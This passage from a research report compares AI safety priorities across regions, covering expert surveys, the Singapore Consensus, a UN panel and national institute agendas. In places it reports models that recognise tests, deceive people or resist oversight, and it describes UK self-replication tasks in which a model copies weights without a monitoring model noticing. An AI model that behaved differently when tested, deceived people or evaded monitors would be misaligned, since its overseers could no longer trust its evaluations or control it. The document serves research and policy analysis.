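| North America | 91 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
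| Europe | 76 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Asia | 17 | 0.2% | 17% |
| Oceania | 15 | 0.5% | 21% |
| Middle East | 6 | 12% | 53% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3 | 34% | 73% |
| Africa | 2 | 49% | 81% |

One more person chose "other". If 30% of African experts hold a view, there is a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) that neither of two African panellists holds it. There is also a 9% chance that both do, which would make a minority view look unanimous. Two people can only produce a share of 0%, 50% or 100%, so no possible result is close to the true 30%.

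Saeri and colleagues report no region for the other 61 panellists. If these resembled the rest, fewer than one of them would be African.

The severity ratings are weaker still, because experts skipped risks they didn't know, and on average only about 35% of the panel rated each one. If the two African panellists chose which risks to rate as the others did, there is a 42% chance that neither rated a typical risk, and a 77% chance that neither rated environmental harm. Even if both rated a risk, their estimate would be almost useless. The estimate for dangerous capabilities, which 120 people rated, has a margin of about 5 points either way. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of raters, so for two people whose ratings varied as much, it would be about 37 points.

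Assuming a random sample is also generous. Saeri and colleagues found panellists through a public form, their own networks, nominations by other panellists, and a database of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts. Oceania has 15 panellists, more than Africa, Latin America and the Middle East combined, probably partly because half the team is in Queensland. An African expert recruited through a colleague at Oxford may think more like people at Oxford than like other African experts.

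Reweighting can't solve this. If the team weighted Africa's answers at 18% of the global average, roughly its share of the world's population, each of the two African panelists would account for 9%. If one of them changed an answer from 3 to 5, the average would move by 0.18, more than three times the gap between the first and fifth most severe risks.

Saeri and colleagues don't compare regions. In their limitations section, they acknowledge that 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, that 68% were men, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried about AI. They suggest re-weighting the sample as one way to make future panels more representative. They have put their data in a public archive. Publishing everyone's region beside their answers could let readers work out what individual panellists, such as the two from Africa, had said, because the paper's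 author list gives the names and affiliations of more than 180 people outside the core team, many of them panellists.

Only North America, with 91 panellists, and Europe, with 76, have enough people for a useful comparison, and even that would be crude. An analyst could reliably detect a gap of about 20 percentage points in the share of panellists who chose a risk as a top concern, such as 25% against 45%, but would often miss smaller differences. The "Asia" group has 17 people from places as different as China, South Korea and Vietnam.

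### How feedback can remove real differences

Between rounds, panellists saw charts of everyone's answers and the written reasons, from which the team had removed names. For at least some questions, an AI-generated summary came before the full comments.

Such feedback is useful when people disagree because they have understood a question differently. For example, one panellist seems to have learned from the feedback. This person first rated schools as minimally vulnerable to risks from interacting AI agents, but changed the rating to highly vulnerable after reading the comments and thinking about how much student data schools hold.

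The same procedure could remove a difference that should stay. Suppose an expert in Lagos gives AI-assisted fraud a 5 for vulnerability because of cases in local banks, then sees on the chart that most of the panel chose 3. The expert may reasonably move to 4 after concluding that the question was about the whole world, or may move to 4 because they feel out of step, without changing their opinion. The final data would show a 4 in either case. The pressure is also uneven, because a group that makes up 1% of the panel hardly changes the chart that everyone else sees.

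Anonymity helps panellists disagree, since nobody has to contradict a famous professor by name. Some panellists kept their unpopular ratings and explained why they thought the others were wrong. One insisted that every kind of actor was highly vulnerable to false information, while acknowledging that this might not be the consensus. Panellists' top concerns also still varied after three rounds, so the process didn't produce general agreement. There's no good evidence that feedback erased regional differences in this study, but most regions had too few panellists for anyone to detect such an effect.

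Comparing each region's answers before and after feedback can show whether regional differences shrank during the process. If African experts start 0.8 points above the rest and finish 0.2 above, their written reasons may show whether they learned something or just went along with the others. The 58 people who didn't complete all three rounds need checking too, because a panel also appears to converge if its dissenters leave.

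### A survey with more people outside the West

The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of an advisory body on AI, includes a survey called the Risk Global Pulse Check. Between 13 and 25 May 2024, 348 people rated their concern, from 1 to 5, that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. They gave an overall rating and then one for each of 14 areas. The survey did not use rounds of feedback to bring their answers closer to agreement.

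The results compare the Western European and Others Group with everyone else. This UN grouping covers western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Israel and Türkiye. "The West" is a convenient label for it, but the comparison group also includes rich countries such as Japan.

The charts of regional averages don't give the size of each group, but we can estimate it. On inaccurate information in critical fields, the West's average was 0.17 below the average for all respondents and 0.35 below the average for non-Western ones. The overall average is therefore about halfway between the two groups' averages, so the groups must have been about equal in size, at roughly 174 people each. All 14 of Eastern Europe's averages are whole numbers divided by 13 (3.85 is 50 ÷ 13, for example), which suggests 13 respondents. The same method gives about 30 for Latin America and the Caribbean.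 That leaves about 130 people, split fairly evenly between Africa and Asia-Pacific. These estimates suggest that Africa had about 65 respondents here, compared with two in the Delphi study.

African respondents had the highest overall concern, at 4.26, and those from Asia-Pacific had the lowest, at 3.79. Western respondents were in between, at 3.93. The table shows eight of the 14 areas and leaves out Eastern Europe because it had so few respondents.

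| Area of harm | West | Africa | Latin America and Caribbean | Asia-Pacific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity | 4.28 | 4.23 | 4.03 | 4.13 |
| State use of AI in armed conflict | 4.03 | 4.45 | 4.43 | 3.93 |
| Discrimination | 3.79 | 4.24 | 4.17 | 3.74 |
| Human rights violations | 3.70 | 4.08 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Inaccurate information in critical fields | 3.53 | 4.03 | 3.71 | 3.87 |
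| Environmental harm | 3.51 | 3.87 | 3.62 | 3.23 |
| Harm to labour | 3.36 | 3.58 | 3.96 | 3.37 |
| Unintended autonomous actions | 2.95 | 3.32 | 3.33 | 3.31 |

Non-Western respondents were more concerned in 12 of the 14 areas, and their average concern across all 14 was 0.13 points higher. Answers to the overall question had a standard deviation of about 1 point, and if the separate areas varied as much, chance would produce gaps of up to about 0.2 between two groups of 174. Three gaps are clearly larger: inaccurate information in critical fields (0.35), unintended autonomous actions (0.34), and corporate use of AI that harms customers (0.29).

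Even these gaps are small compared with the disagreement within each group. If two equal-sized groups have average ratings 0.35 points apart, and ratings within each group have a standard deviation of about 1 point, group membership explains only about 3% of the variation in ratings. Being from outside the West is therefore a poor predictor of a respondent's rating.

The order of concerns was also very similar. The rank correlation between the West and the rest is about 0.93, where 1 means the two orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Africa's correlation with the West is 0.94, although African ratings averaged 0.28 points higher. A funder dividing a fixed research budget needs to know which problems come first, not how worried people are in general. Part of the difference in average ratings may also come from people in some places giving high ratings more readily.

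Some rankings did differ between regions, however. Damage to information integrity ranked first in the West and fourth in Africa, where states' use of AI in armed conflict ranked first. Harm to labour ranked 12th in the West and 8th in Latin America and the Caribbean. The correlations between the West and the other two large groups, Latin America and Asia-Pacific, were lower, at about 0.84.

Comparing the West with all other regions combined also hides disagreement among those regions. On human rights violations, Africa (4.08) is above the West (3.70) and Asia-Pacific (3.51) is below it. The gap of 0.57 between Africa and Asia-Pacific is larger than any gap between the West and the combined non-Western group, and groups of 65 would rarely differ that much by chance. A funder who averaged Africa and Asia-Pacific would get a figure close to the Western one and might conclude that all the regions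 agreed.

Gender made more difference than region. Women were more concerned than men in all 14 areas, by an average of 0.35 points, with gaps of 0.63 on human rights violations and 0.60 on discrimination. If women made up 60% of respondents in one region and 40% in another, that alone would create an average gap of about 0.07, roughly half the observed gap between the West and other regions. Technical experience made less difference. The 127 people who reported expertise in training or developing AI were slightly less concerned about most areas.

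The United Nations survey measured concern, not research priorities, and respondents could rate only the items listed. The list had no separate item for failures in particular languages, for instance. Respondents answered in May 2024 about the 18 months to November 2025, so their low concern about autonomous systems may be a poor guide to how they would answer now.

### A study that could settle the question

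A better study would need about 174 people per region to detect a difference of 0.3 points reliably. This assumes that answers vary by about 1 point, and uses the usual formula for finding a true difference four times out of five at the 5% significance level:

n = 2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.3)² ≈ 174

Detecting a difference of 0.5 points would take 63 raters per region. If people rate only the problems they know, as in the Delphi study, each problem must still have the full number of raters. On average, 35% of the Delphi panel rated each problem. At that rate, getting 174 raters per problem would mean recruiting about 500 people in every region. Some regions may not have 500 AI safety specialists, so organisers would have to include doctors, bank fraud investigators, telecoms engineers and others who deal with AI failures, and recruit the same mix of professions in every region.

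Panelists should rate each problem twice, once for the world and once for their own country. If Kenyans and Canadians agree about the world but not about their own countries, they probably face different conditions. If they disagree about the world, they may have different evidence or values, and their written reasons can help show which. Panelists should also rate how much a given sum of research money would achieve if it were spent in their own country, and if researchers could spend it anywhere. This would help distinguish a lack of need for the research from a lack of laboratories to do it. An open question at the start would let panelists name problems missing from the list.

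The organisers should publish, for each region, the answers panellists gave before seeing any feedback, with margins of error and adjustments for profession and gender. Finding no difference would show that regions agree only if the margins were narrow enough to rule out any gap that would change what a funder pays for.

A Delphi study could then follow, with a separate panel in each region. Each panel would first discuss the problems on its own, so that its members could develop a local view before encountering a larger majority. The panels would then exchange their reasons and vote again. If the African panel still ranked a problem third and the European panel still ranked it twelfth after reading each other's arguments, misunderstanding would be a much less likely explanation for the difference.

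## What have scientists from different countries agreed on?

In 2025 and 2026, scientists from American, Chinese and other institutions met, argued over drafts and put their names to the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. They agreed on a long list of problems worth studying, but not on an order of priority. Hardly any of them worked in Africa or Latin America. A United Nations panel with far more members from those regions shares many of their concerns but pays more attention to languages, human rights and unequal access to AI.

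### How a draft became a consensus

*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries in Singapore in April 2025. A planning committee of eight wrote a draft and sent it to every participant. The committee then revised it over several rounds using written and in-person comments, aiming to keep points of broad consensus.

The committee based the draft mainly on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It also used 13 earlier research agendas and reviews, including ones from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the UK's AI safety institute and NIST, the American standards agency. One of the 13 was the 2024 review by Anwar and colleagues, which O'Brien and colleagues used as the main basis for their survey's list of topics. This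 partly explains why the survey and the Consensus cover similar topics.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) used the same procedure for the second edition. They held a meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026, again with more than 100 people, this time from 13 countries, and published the result in July.

This is a good way to collect topics, but it reveals little about how much anyone cares about them, because a contributor who thinks a topic is unimportant can just leave it in the draft. Adding a topic takes more effort, since someone has to propose it and persuade the others. A problem that is urgent in two of the 13 countries and unknown in the rest may therefore never become a point of broad consensus. Song and colleagues say they tried to include topics suggested by people in universities, companies and civil society, which should help. But neither edition lists the suggestions the committee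 rejected, so outsiders can't check what kinds of problems it left out.

### Who took part

The 2025 contributors included people from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In 2026, employees of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei joined them. Five members of the 2026 steering committee worked for Chinese institutions, four for American ones, three for Singaporean ones and two for Canadian ones. One of the three lead writers that year worked for Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, whereas nobody on the 2025 writing team came from a Chinese institution.

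The agreement is impressive because it includes people at rival companies in rival countries. But the 2025 contributors took part as individuals, and neither list of contributors includes a US federal agency. The Consensus is evidence that some American and Chinese scientists consider the same problems worth studying, but not that either government would fund research on them.

In 2025, only one contributor had a Latin American affiliation, Nayat Sanchez-Pi of Inria Chile, which is part of a French research institute. None had an African one. In 2026, no affiliation was identifiably Latin American. None was clearly African either, but the list gives no country for one organisation (Action Lab) and no employer for several people, so there may have been African participants. An employer is also weak evidence of where someone comes from, since a Kenyan scientist at Oxford would appear in these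 lists under a British institution.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote in English and that their contributors represented only some parts of the world. They also note that an estimated 6.8 billion people don't use generative AI and so take little part in the discussion.

### What changed in 2026

The 2025 edition had three parts. Risk assessment covered ways to find out how likely and how severe a harm is, such as tests and audits. Development covered how to specify what an AI system should do, how to build it, and how to check that it works as specified. Control covered monitoring a system after release and intervening when it misbehaves.

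In 2026, Bengio and colleagues made societal resilience a fourth part. It covers how society can prepare for, withstand and recover from the failures and misuse that safeguards don't prevent. They say it has its own part because the growing number of incidents shows that prevention isn't enough.

Some of this material is rearranged from the 2025 edition, whose section on control already had a short passage on resilience and a longer one on monitoring the wider AI ecosystem. The new part combines these with incident response and technical infrastructure for AI agents, such as ways to identify them. The main report no longer has a section on corrigibility (designing AI so that authorised people can change its goals or shut it down). Bengio and colleagues don't explain why, so readers can't tell whether the contributors changed their minds or the writers just needed the space.

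They single out three priorities because of developments over the past year:

| Priority | Reasons given | Examples of research |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | More AI-assisted cyberattacks and sexual deepfakes; models that beat PhD-level experts on some biological and chemical tests | Harder tests of hacking ability, faster repair of software flaws, screening of DNA orders |
| Open-weight models | Only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models; users can remove the safeguards | Filtering dangerous material out of training data, safeguards that survive retraining, tracing harmful models |
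| AI that resists oversight | Models that recognise tests; developers who use AI to supervise AI | Tests that models can't distinguish from real use, ways to check AI supervisors |

The second and third are strong candidates for global priorities because the underlying problem is much the same everywhere. Anyone in the world can download an open-weight model. If a model behaves well only when it notices that it is being tested, tests become less reliable in every country. Bengio and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests models for other companies, had this problem with Anthropic's Claude 4.6. The model so often mentioned that it was being tested that Apollo concluded the test results weren't reliable evidence of how well aligned it was.

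Research on making open-weight models safer also produces results that others, including governments, can build on without repeating the experiments. Developers can train a finished model to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but the best methods so far resist only a few hundred steps of retraining aimed at restoring it. In one experiment, researchers instead removed text about biological hazards from the training data, which made the model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material as standard methods applied after training did.

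The science on sexual deepfakes of children, by contrast, is comparatively mature, according to Bengio and colleagues. They say the main obstacles are standardisation, adoption and safeguards that people can strip out. Only the last clearly calls for more technical research. A country could therefore rank this harm first and still sensibly spend most of its money on enforcement rather than research.

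### One list, no order

Bengio and colleagues report "a high level of agreement among the contributors on priorities", but a few sentences later they say that not all contributors agree on how best to prioritise the research objectives. These statements are compatible if "priorities" means problems worth working on, but not if it means a ranking. The Consensus is a common list, the least demanding of the four kinds of shared agenda described at the start.

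Nobody scored or voted on the topics in either edition, as far as the published accounts show. Unlike with the three surveys, readers can't see how much the contributors disagreed, such as whether 95 or 55 of them would have put open-weight models among the top three concerns. The 2026 edition includes a guide for policymakers that lists the directions "experts judge most urgent" in seven areas, from cyber misuse to mental health, but it doesn't explain how the experts judged urgency. It also doesn't rank the seven areas against each other, which is what a ministry with a limited budget would most need to know.

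People can agree on a list of research priorities even when they disagree about the facts. Song and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report on whether humans could lose control of AI within several years. Some experts find this implausible, some find it likely, and others give it a modest chance. All of them can still support research on measuring the risk, and Song and colleagues argue that the disagreement is a reason to do it. But the experts would probably want to spend very different amounts on it.

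Much of the agreement also depends on what the organisers left out. Both editions cover technical research on general-purpose AI and exclude policy research and narrow systems such as self-driving cars. The Consensus therefore offers little help to a government worried mainly about face-recognition systems that lead police to arrest the wrong people. Leaving out policy probably also made agreement easier, because American and Chinese scientists can more readily agree that AI companies need better tests than on who should have the power to inspect those companies.

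Bengio and colleagues don't claim that technical research is enough. They say that researchers had predicted some prominent recent incidents and had known for years how to reduce the risk, but companies lacked the incentives to act. For these harms, research on what makes companies adopt existing safeguards might be more valuable than research on new ones, but most of it would count as policy research and fall outside the list.

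The Consensus does mention local needs in places. The 2026 edition calls for safety tests that work across many languages, which the 2025 edition did not list among its goals for testing. This is only one bullet point in a report of more than 50 pages, but a country whose main language is poorly covered by existing tests could make it the top priority and still follow the Consensus.

### Research that rivals can share

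Both editions mark certain topics as "areas of mutual interest". Song and colleagues define these as research and information that developers would have their own interest in sharing widely. The 2026 definition by Bengio and colleagues requires only that developers have little to lose by collaborating. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete to sell aircraft but share safety information. The idea comes from work by Bucknall and colleagues on where geopolitical rivals could cooperate on technical safety.

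The examples include reports of serious incidents, thresholds for unacceptable risk, standard ways for AI agents to identify themselves, and filters that remove child abuse material and bioweapon instructions from training data. A company gives away almost no advantage by sharing such a filter, because no developer gains from having that material in its data. Bengio and colleagues also include hardware that could prove what a computer is running without revealing the model, so that countries could check each other's compliance with an agreement.

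The argument is weaker where safety research also reveals how to cause harm. A method that draws out a model's hidden hacking abilities helps testers, but it would also help an intelligence agency that wanted to use those abilities. Song and colleagues accept that methods for eliciting more dangerous abilities could be too sensitive to share. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in both editions that no country benefits when AI incidents occur, because a state that uses AI to break into a rival's networks presumably expects to benefit.

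Even where the argument works, it only shows that countries can share the research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter for bioweapon instructions is worth 100 to Country A and 5 to Country B, and that sharing it has a downside of 1 for each. Both benefit overall, so the filter is an area of mutual interest. But another project, such as safety tests in its own language, may be worth 50 to Country B. It should then use the filter and spend its own research money on the tests.

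The idea also mainly concerns developers that compete with each other, and most countries have no frontier developers. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, China produced 35 and the rest of the world produced 13. Most other countries have few secrets of this kind to protect. They would benefit from an arrangement between American and Chinese labs if the results were public, or at least available to them, but much less if the labs shared results only with each other.

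### A panel with more of the world on it

The UN General Assembly set up the panel in 2025 to assess the evidence on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks. Bengio chairs it with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Its 40 members come from 37 countries, and only four come from the United States or China.

| | Singapore Consensus 2025 | Singapore Consensus 2026 | UN panel 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
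| People | Over 100 | Over 100 | 40 |
| Countries | 11 | 13 | 37 |
| From Africa | None by affiliation | None clearly identifiable | 8 |
| From Latin America and the Caribbean | 1 by affiliation | None clearly identifiable | 4 |

The comparison is rough, because the panel lists its members by country and the Consensus lists contributors by employer. Some of the panel's eight African members may work outside Africa. Still, 12 of its 40 members come from regions that the Singapore meetings barely included.

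The panel shares many of the Consensus's technical concerns. Its members write that models can deceive people and may recognise when they are being tested, that nobody has reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous agents, and that users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models. This is evidence that such worries are not limited to rich countries. The evidence would be stronger if the groups were fully independent, but Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sat on both Singapore committees. However, only one other panel member, Leslie Teo of Singapore, appears among the Consensus contributors, so most of the panel had no part in writing it.

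The International AI Safety Report is closer to the Consensus than to the UN panel's work. The UK government published the first full edition in January 2025, and Bengio and colleagues say that 29 national governments back the report. It reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI, and the Consensus turns that evidence into a research agenda. The 2026 editions of the two documents match closely enough that Bengio and colleagues link the Consensus's new part on resilience to a chapter of the report. They also cite the report as evidence that models can recognise tests.

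The UN panel covers more kinds of harm than the Consensus does. It gives whole sections to the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries, the loss of a shared sense of what is true, human rights, and the "AI divide", by which it means unequal access to AI and unequal power to shape it. The panel reports that three-quarters of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States, and that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance. It also argues that misuse may do more damage in the Global South, where people have fewer resources to prevent harm and recover from it.

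African and Latin American members of the UN panel may have put these subjects on the agenda, but the panel also had a broader job. It had to assess opportunities and risks across seven domains, from agriculture to children's safety, whereas the Consensus was limited to technical research. A 40-member panel drawn entirely from California would also have written about jobs and human rights if given the same instructions. The UN panel doesn't rank harms or research topics, so nobody can say whether its members would put the AI divide above loss of control.

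The two groups' treatment of open-weight models shows more clearly how priorities could differ. Bengio and colleagues recognise that these models spread power more widely and help researchers, but mostly discuss how to prevent and withstand their misuse. The UN panel gives more weight to their benefits for countries that can't build their own. Local developers can adapt them, sensitive data can stay in the country and the company that made the model can't cut off access. The panel also accepts that retraining can remove safeguards, so both groups have reason to want safeguards that survive it. But a country that depends on open-weight models also needs to retrain them for its own languages and services, so a method that blocked harmful retraining by making all retraining harder might suit the United States but be useless to Senegal.

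The panel also finds that research on AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings, and that economic studies favour advanced economies, large firms and formal jobs. This gap in the evidence affects the Consensus. To show how it could mislead, the panel notes that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes this as evidence that institutions change what the technology does. The comparison is loose, since the panel gives no matching age group for Denmark, but if results can differ this much between two rich countries, neither is a safe guide to Uganda, where many people work informally.

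An agenda compiled from published research will tend to miss problems that researchers haven't studied. Adding African and Latin American scientists to the next Singapore meeting would help, since they could point out what is missing. But if they had to support each suggestion with existing studies, the least-studied problems would still be the hardest to add. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027. Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, says the next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027.

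## Do countries pursue different AI safety research?

Governments can't fund everything on the Singapore list, so what they fund and test should give some idea of their priorities. Official bodies in Britain, the United States and China all want to know whether AI could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Beyond that, Britain funds theoretical work on how to make AI systems honest, the US government looks for hidden backdoors in Chinese models, and Chinese regulators require developers to show that a chatbot upholds "core socialist values". But many of these differences come from law, trade policy or how agencies divide their work, so they are weak evidence of which problems each country considers most important.

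### What each country's bodies say they study

The UK government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In February 2025 it renamed it the AI Security Institute (techUK, *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda*, 2025), and the institute published a research agenda in May. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* names six areas of risk: cyberattacks, misuse of advanced science, other crime, AI systems that act on their own, effects on society, and AI's influence on what people think and do. Other teams work on safeguards, on control (stopping an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to) and on alignment (preventing it from trying).

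When the institute chooses topics, it considers whether a harm could be severe and widespread or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes the harm much worse, and whether a government-backed research organisation is the best body to deliver a solution. The third criterion doesn't measure importance, so the agenda could omit a serious problem just because universities already handle it well. The institute also keeps some of its objectives secret, so its public agenda is incomplete in the areas closest to national security.

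The equivalent American body began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's mandate is to test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also evaluates foreign AI systems, including for possible backdoors, and tracks international competition. Part of its job is to defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

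China spreads AI safety work across regulators, standards committees and laboratories. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes the main documents. TC260, a national standards committee, and the country's computer emergency team published the AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and updated it in September 2025. The voluntary framework covers risks from the technology itself, from particular uses and to society, including the spread of weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control. In July 2025, the non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework specifically for catastrophic risks from general-purpose AI.

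| Body | Stated topics | Money or members | Date of document |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyberattacks, dual-use science, crime, autonomous systems, societal resilience, human influence, safeguards, control, alignment, evaluation methods | About £66 million a year | May 2025 |
| US CAISSI | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; foreign models, backdoors and influence; international competition; voluntary standards | About $10 million a year | November 2026 |
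| NIST AI Consortium (US) | Testing methods, risks and impacts, flaws in generative AI, documentation, chemical and biological security | About 280 member organisations | May 2026 |
| TC260 and China's computer emergency team | Risks from the technology, its uses and its effects on society, including weapons and loss of control | Guidance, not a research fund | September 2025 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Cyberattacks, biological threats, loss of control | Guidance, not a research fund | July 2025 |
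| European Union (code of practice) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Commitments by companies, not a research fund | July 2025 |

The British budget figure comes from an opinion column, Mint's *AI oversight*, which also gives the American figure. An Associated Press report published by WSOC-TV, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, supports both figures. It puts the American budget at about $10 million, roughly one-eighth of the British one.

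The last three rows describe a different kind of document from the first two. The Chinese and European texts mainly specify what developers should test, so they show what officials and experts want studied but not how much public money goes into studying it.

### The same questions, and sometimes the same tests

Some of the closest similarities are between British and Chinese work on hacking. The UK institute wants to find out whether AI lets unskilled people carry out attacks they otherwise couldn't. It plans to give one group of less sophisticated users an AI model and another only the internet, then compare how well they do on hacking tasks. Zhang and colleagues report that a government-affiliated Chinese institute tested 15 code-writing models in November 2025 and judged two to be high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without professional skills could get the models to produce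 complete attack code.

Researchers in both countries have also looked at whether AI systems can copy themselves. The UK institute built 50 tasks that cover the steps a model would need to take to replicate itself across the internet. In one task, the model must copy out a set of model weights while completing a legitimate job, without a second model noticing. The Chinese company DeepSeek has reportedly tested its own models for self-replication and hacking, but it hasn't published the results.

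Britain's AI Security Institute and the American centre have both assessed GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open-weight Chinese models. The British institute found that they were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

The rules for acting on test results are also becoming more alike. Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits. A model that approaches a yellow line needs extra protection and oversight, and one that crosses a red line may face restrictions on its development or release. One red line concerns models that make harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread. Companies that follow the European Union's code likewise define tiers of risk by what a model can do, including at least one tier that no current model has reached.

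Zhang and colleagues write that other jurisdictions are "independently reaching similar conclusions" about catastrophic risks, but these groups weren't working in isolation. The Chinese report on code-writing models refers to risk frameworks from the European Union, the UK and major AI developers. For biological risks, the Shanghai framework recommends WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, two sets of test questions created by American research groups. The similar conclusions are therefore weaker evidence of shared priorities than they would be if each group had reached them independently.

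A laboratory that borrows a test can still be sincerely concerned about the risk, since it has every reason to use a good existing test rather than write another. But ready-made tests make some problems much easier to study than others. A team in Shanghai can download a biology benchmark, but to check whether a chatbot gives safe medical advice in Cantonese, it may have to write the questions itself. Similar research programmes could therefore mean that the problems matter equally everywhere, or only that the tests for some problems are easy to reuse elsewhere.

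Zhang and colleagues also want Chinese regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks, and their argument is stronger if the rest of the world is moving the same way. They describe existing Chinese rules more cautiously, as primarily targeting harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes.

### Content, discrimination and foreign models

China's binding rules focus mainly on content. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI capable of influencing public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. They must show that a model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, treats customers fairly, respects individual rights, and is reasonably transparent and reliable. A national standard from April 2025 turns these goals into 31 categories of risk with detailed criteria for testing.

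Tests for catastrophic risk, by contrast, are largely voluntary. Seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments in December 2024, and in July 2025 five more signed an updated version that includes stronger assessment of misuse "in frontier fields". A developer with ten testers will presumably assign them to the mandatory content checks first, even if the testers worry more about biological weapons.

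The United States has almost the reverse arrangement. It has no comprehensive federal law on AI, but since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including models that help with weapons or cyberattacks and models that evade control. New York has passed a similar law. American and Chinese developers could therefore run quite different tests even if they agree on which risks are worst.

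Discrimination is one of the five broad areas in the Chinese standard, alongside content, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. It has no separate strand in the UK agenda and doesn't appear in the American centre's mandate. The consortium of companies and universities that NIST runs has a group on "bias effects" and the limitations of generative AI, but the group's planned work isn't research on unfair treatment. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* reports that the group will work with a research agency for the intelligence services on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, flawed reasoning and security weaknesses, so that analysts can use language models in intelligence work.

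This does not prove that China does more research on discrimination. A compliance checklist item may involve a few hundred standard questions and no new science. A British or American university may also study discrimination for years without involving a national institute.

Research on how AI influences people also varies by country. The UK institute runs experiments on persuasion, emotional attachment to chatbots and influence that people don't notice, so a British researcher might study how any chatbot affects a lonely user. The American centre looks for malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems, which might mean studying what a foreign government could do through a particular chatbot. The European Union's code is closer to the British approach, since harmful manipulation is one of the four main risks it covers.

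Local values can directly influence this research. In a survey of more than a thousand people, the UK institute found that most British respondents thought AI should refrain from expressing emotions and should disclose that it isn't human. A developer could treat refraining from expressing emotions as a safety requirement in Britain. Another survey would be needed to find out whether people in Japan or Brazil would want the same thing.

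The British programme treats deepfakes mostly as a crime problem. The institute plans to test whether AI-generated audio, images and video help criminals impersonate people in scams, and it is exploring ways to combat AI-generated sexual images of children. The American mandate doesn't mention either problem. Neither document mentions tests in languages other than English, although several national institutes have jointly tested models in different languages.

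Britain and the United States each prioritise their own national security. The UK institute works with the Home Office on crimes that could harm UK citizens. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (March 2026) listed five focus areas for the American centre: spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, securing the deployment of American AI, and protecting American AI from adversaries. At least three of the five would make no sense as global priorities, because other countries can't all want American AI to win.

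### From "safety" to "security"

In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which looks like a change of priorities. According to techUK, the government announced the new name with "a strengthened focus on security risks". If the institute's research had changed to match, one would expect less work on problems that have no attacker, such as AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

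The AI Security Institute's programme doesn't fit that prediction. Its agenda, published three months after the change, includes both control and alignment. The alignment team wants to guarantee that AI systems stay honest even if they become far more capable than people, and it uses ideas from game theory and the mathematics of computation. In February 2026, the institute announced 60 funded alignment projects, and the programme's total funding from the institute and its partners had reached £27 million.

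The research on society expanded even as the name became narrower. Societal resilience, a new activity for 2025, covers overreliance on AI, changes in the labour market and instability when many AI agents interact, most of which would fit the old name.

Testing also continued through the institute's change to a "security" body. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (December 2025) describes two years of tests, starting more than a year before that change, in areas such as cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence.

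In November 2026, the institute warned the prime minister that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The institute wrote in its letter that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Readers who relied on the institute's name would expect a warning about hackers and miss its concern about AI that nobody can control.

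The new language may still affect who gets funding. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million programme that offers up to £200,000 per project and focuses on areas critical to national security. A researcher who studies why hospital staff trust wrong advice from AI might not apply, while another researcher might describe the same experiment as protecting a critical system from failure and get the grant. Titles and abstracts could therefore change much more than the experiments themselves.

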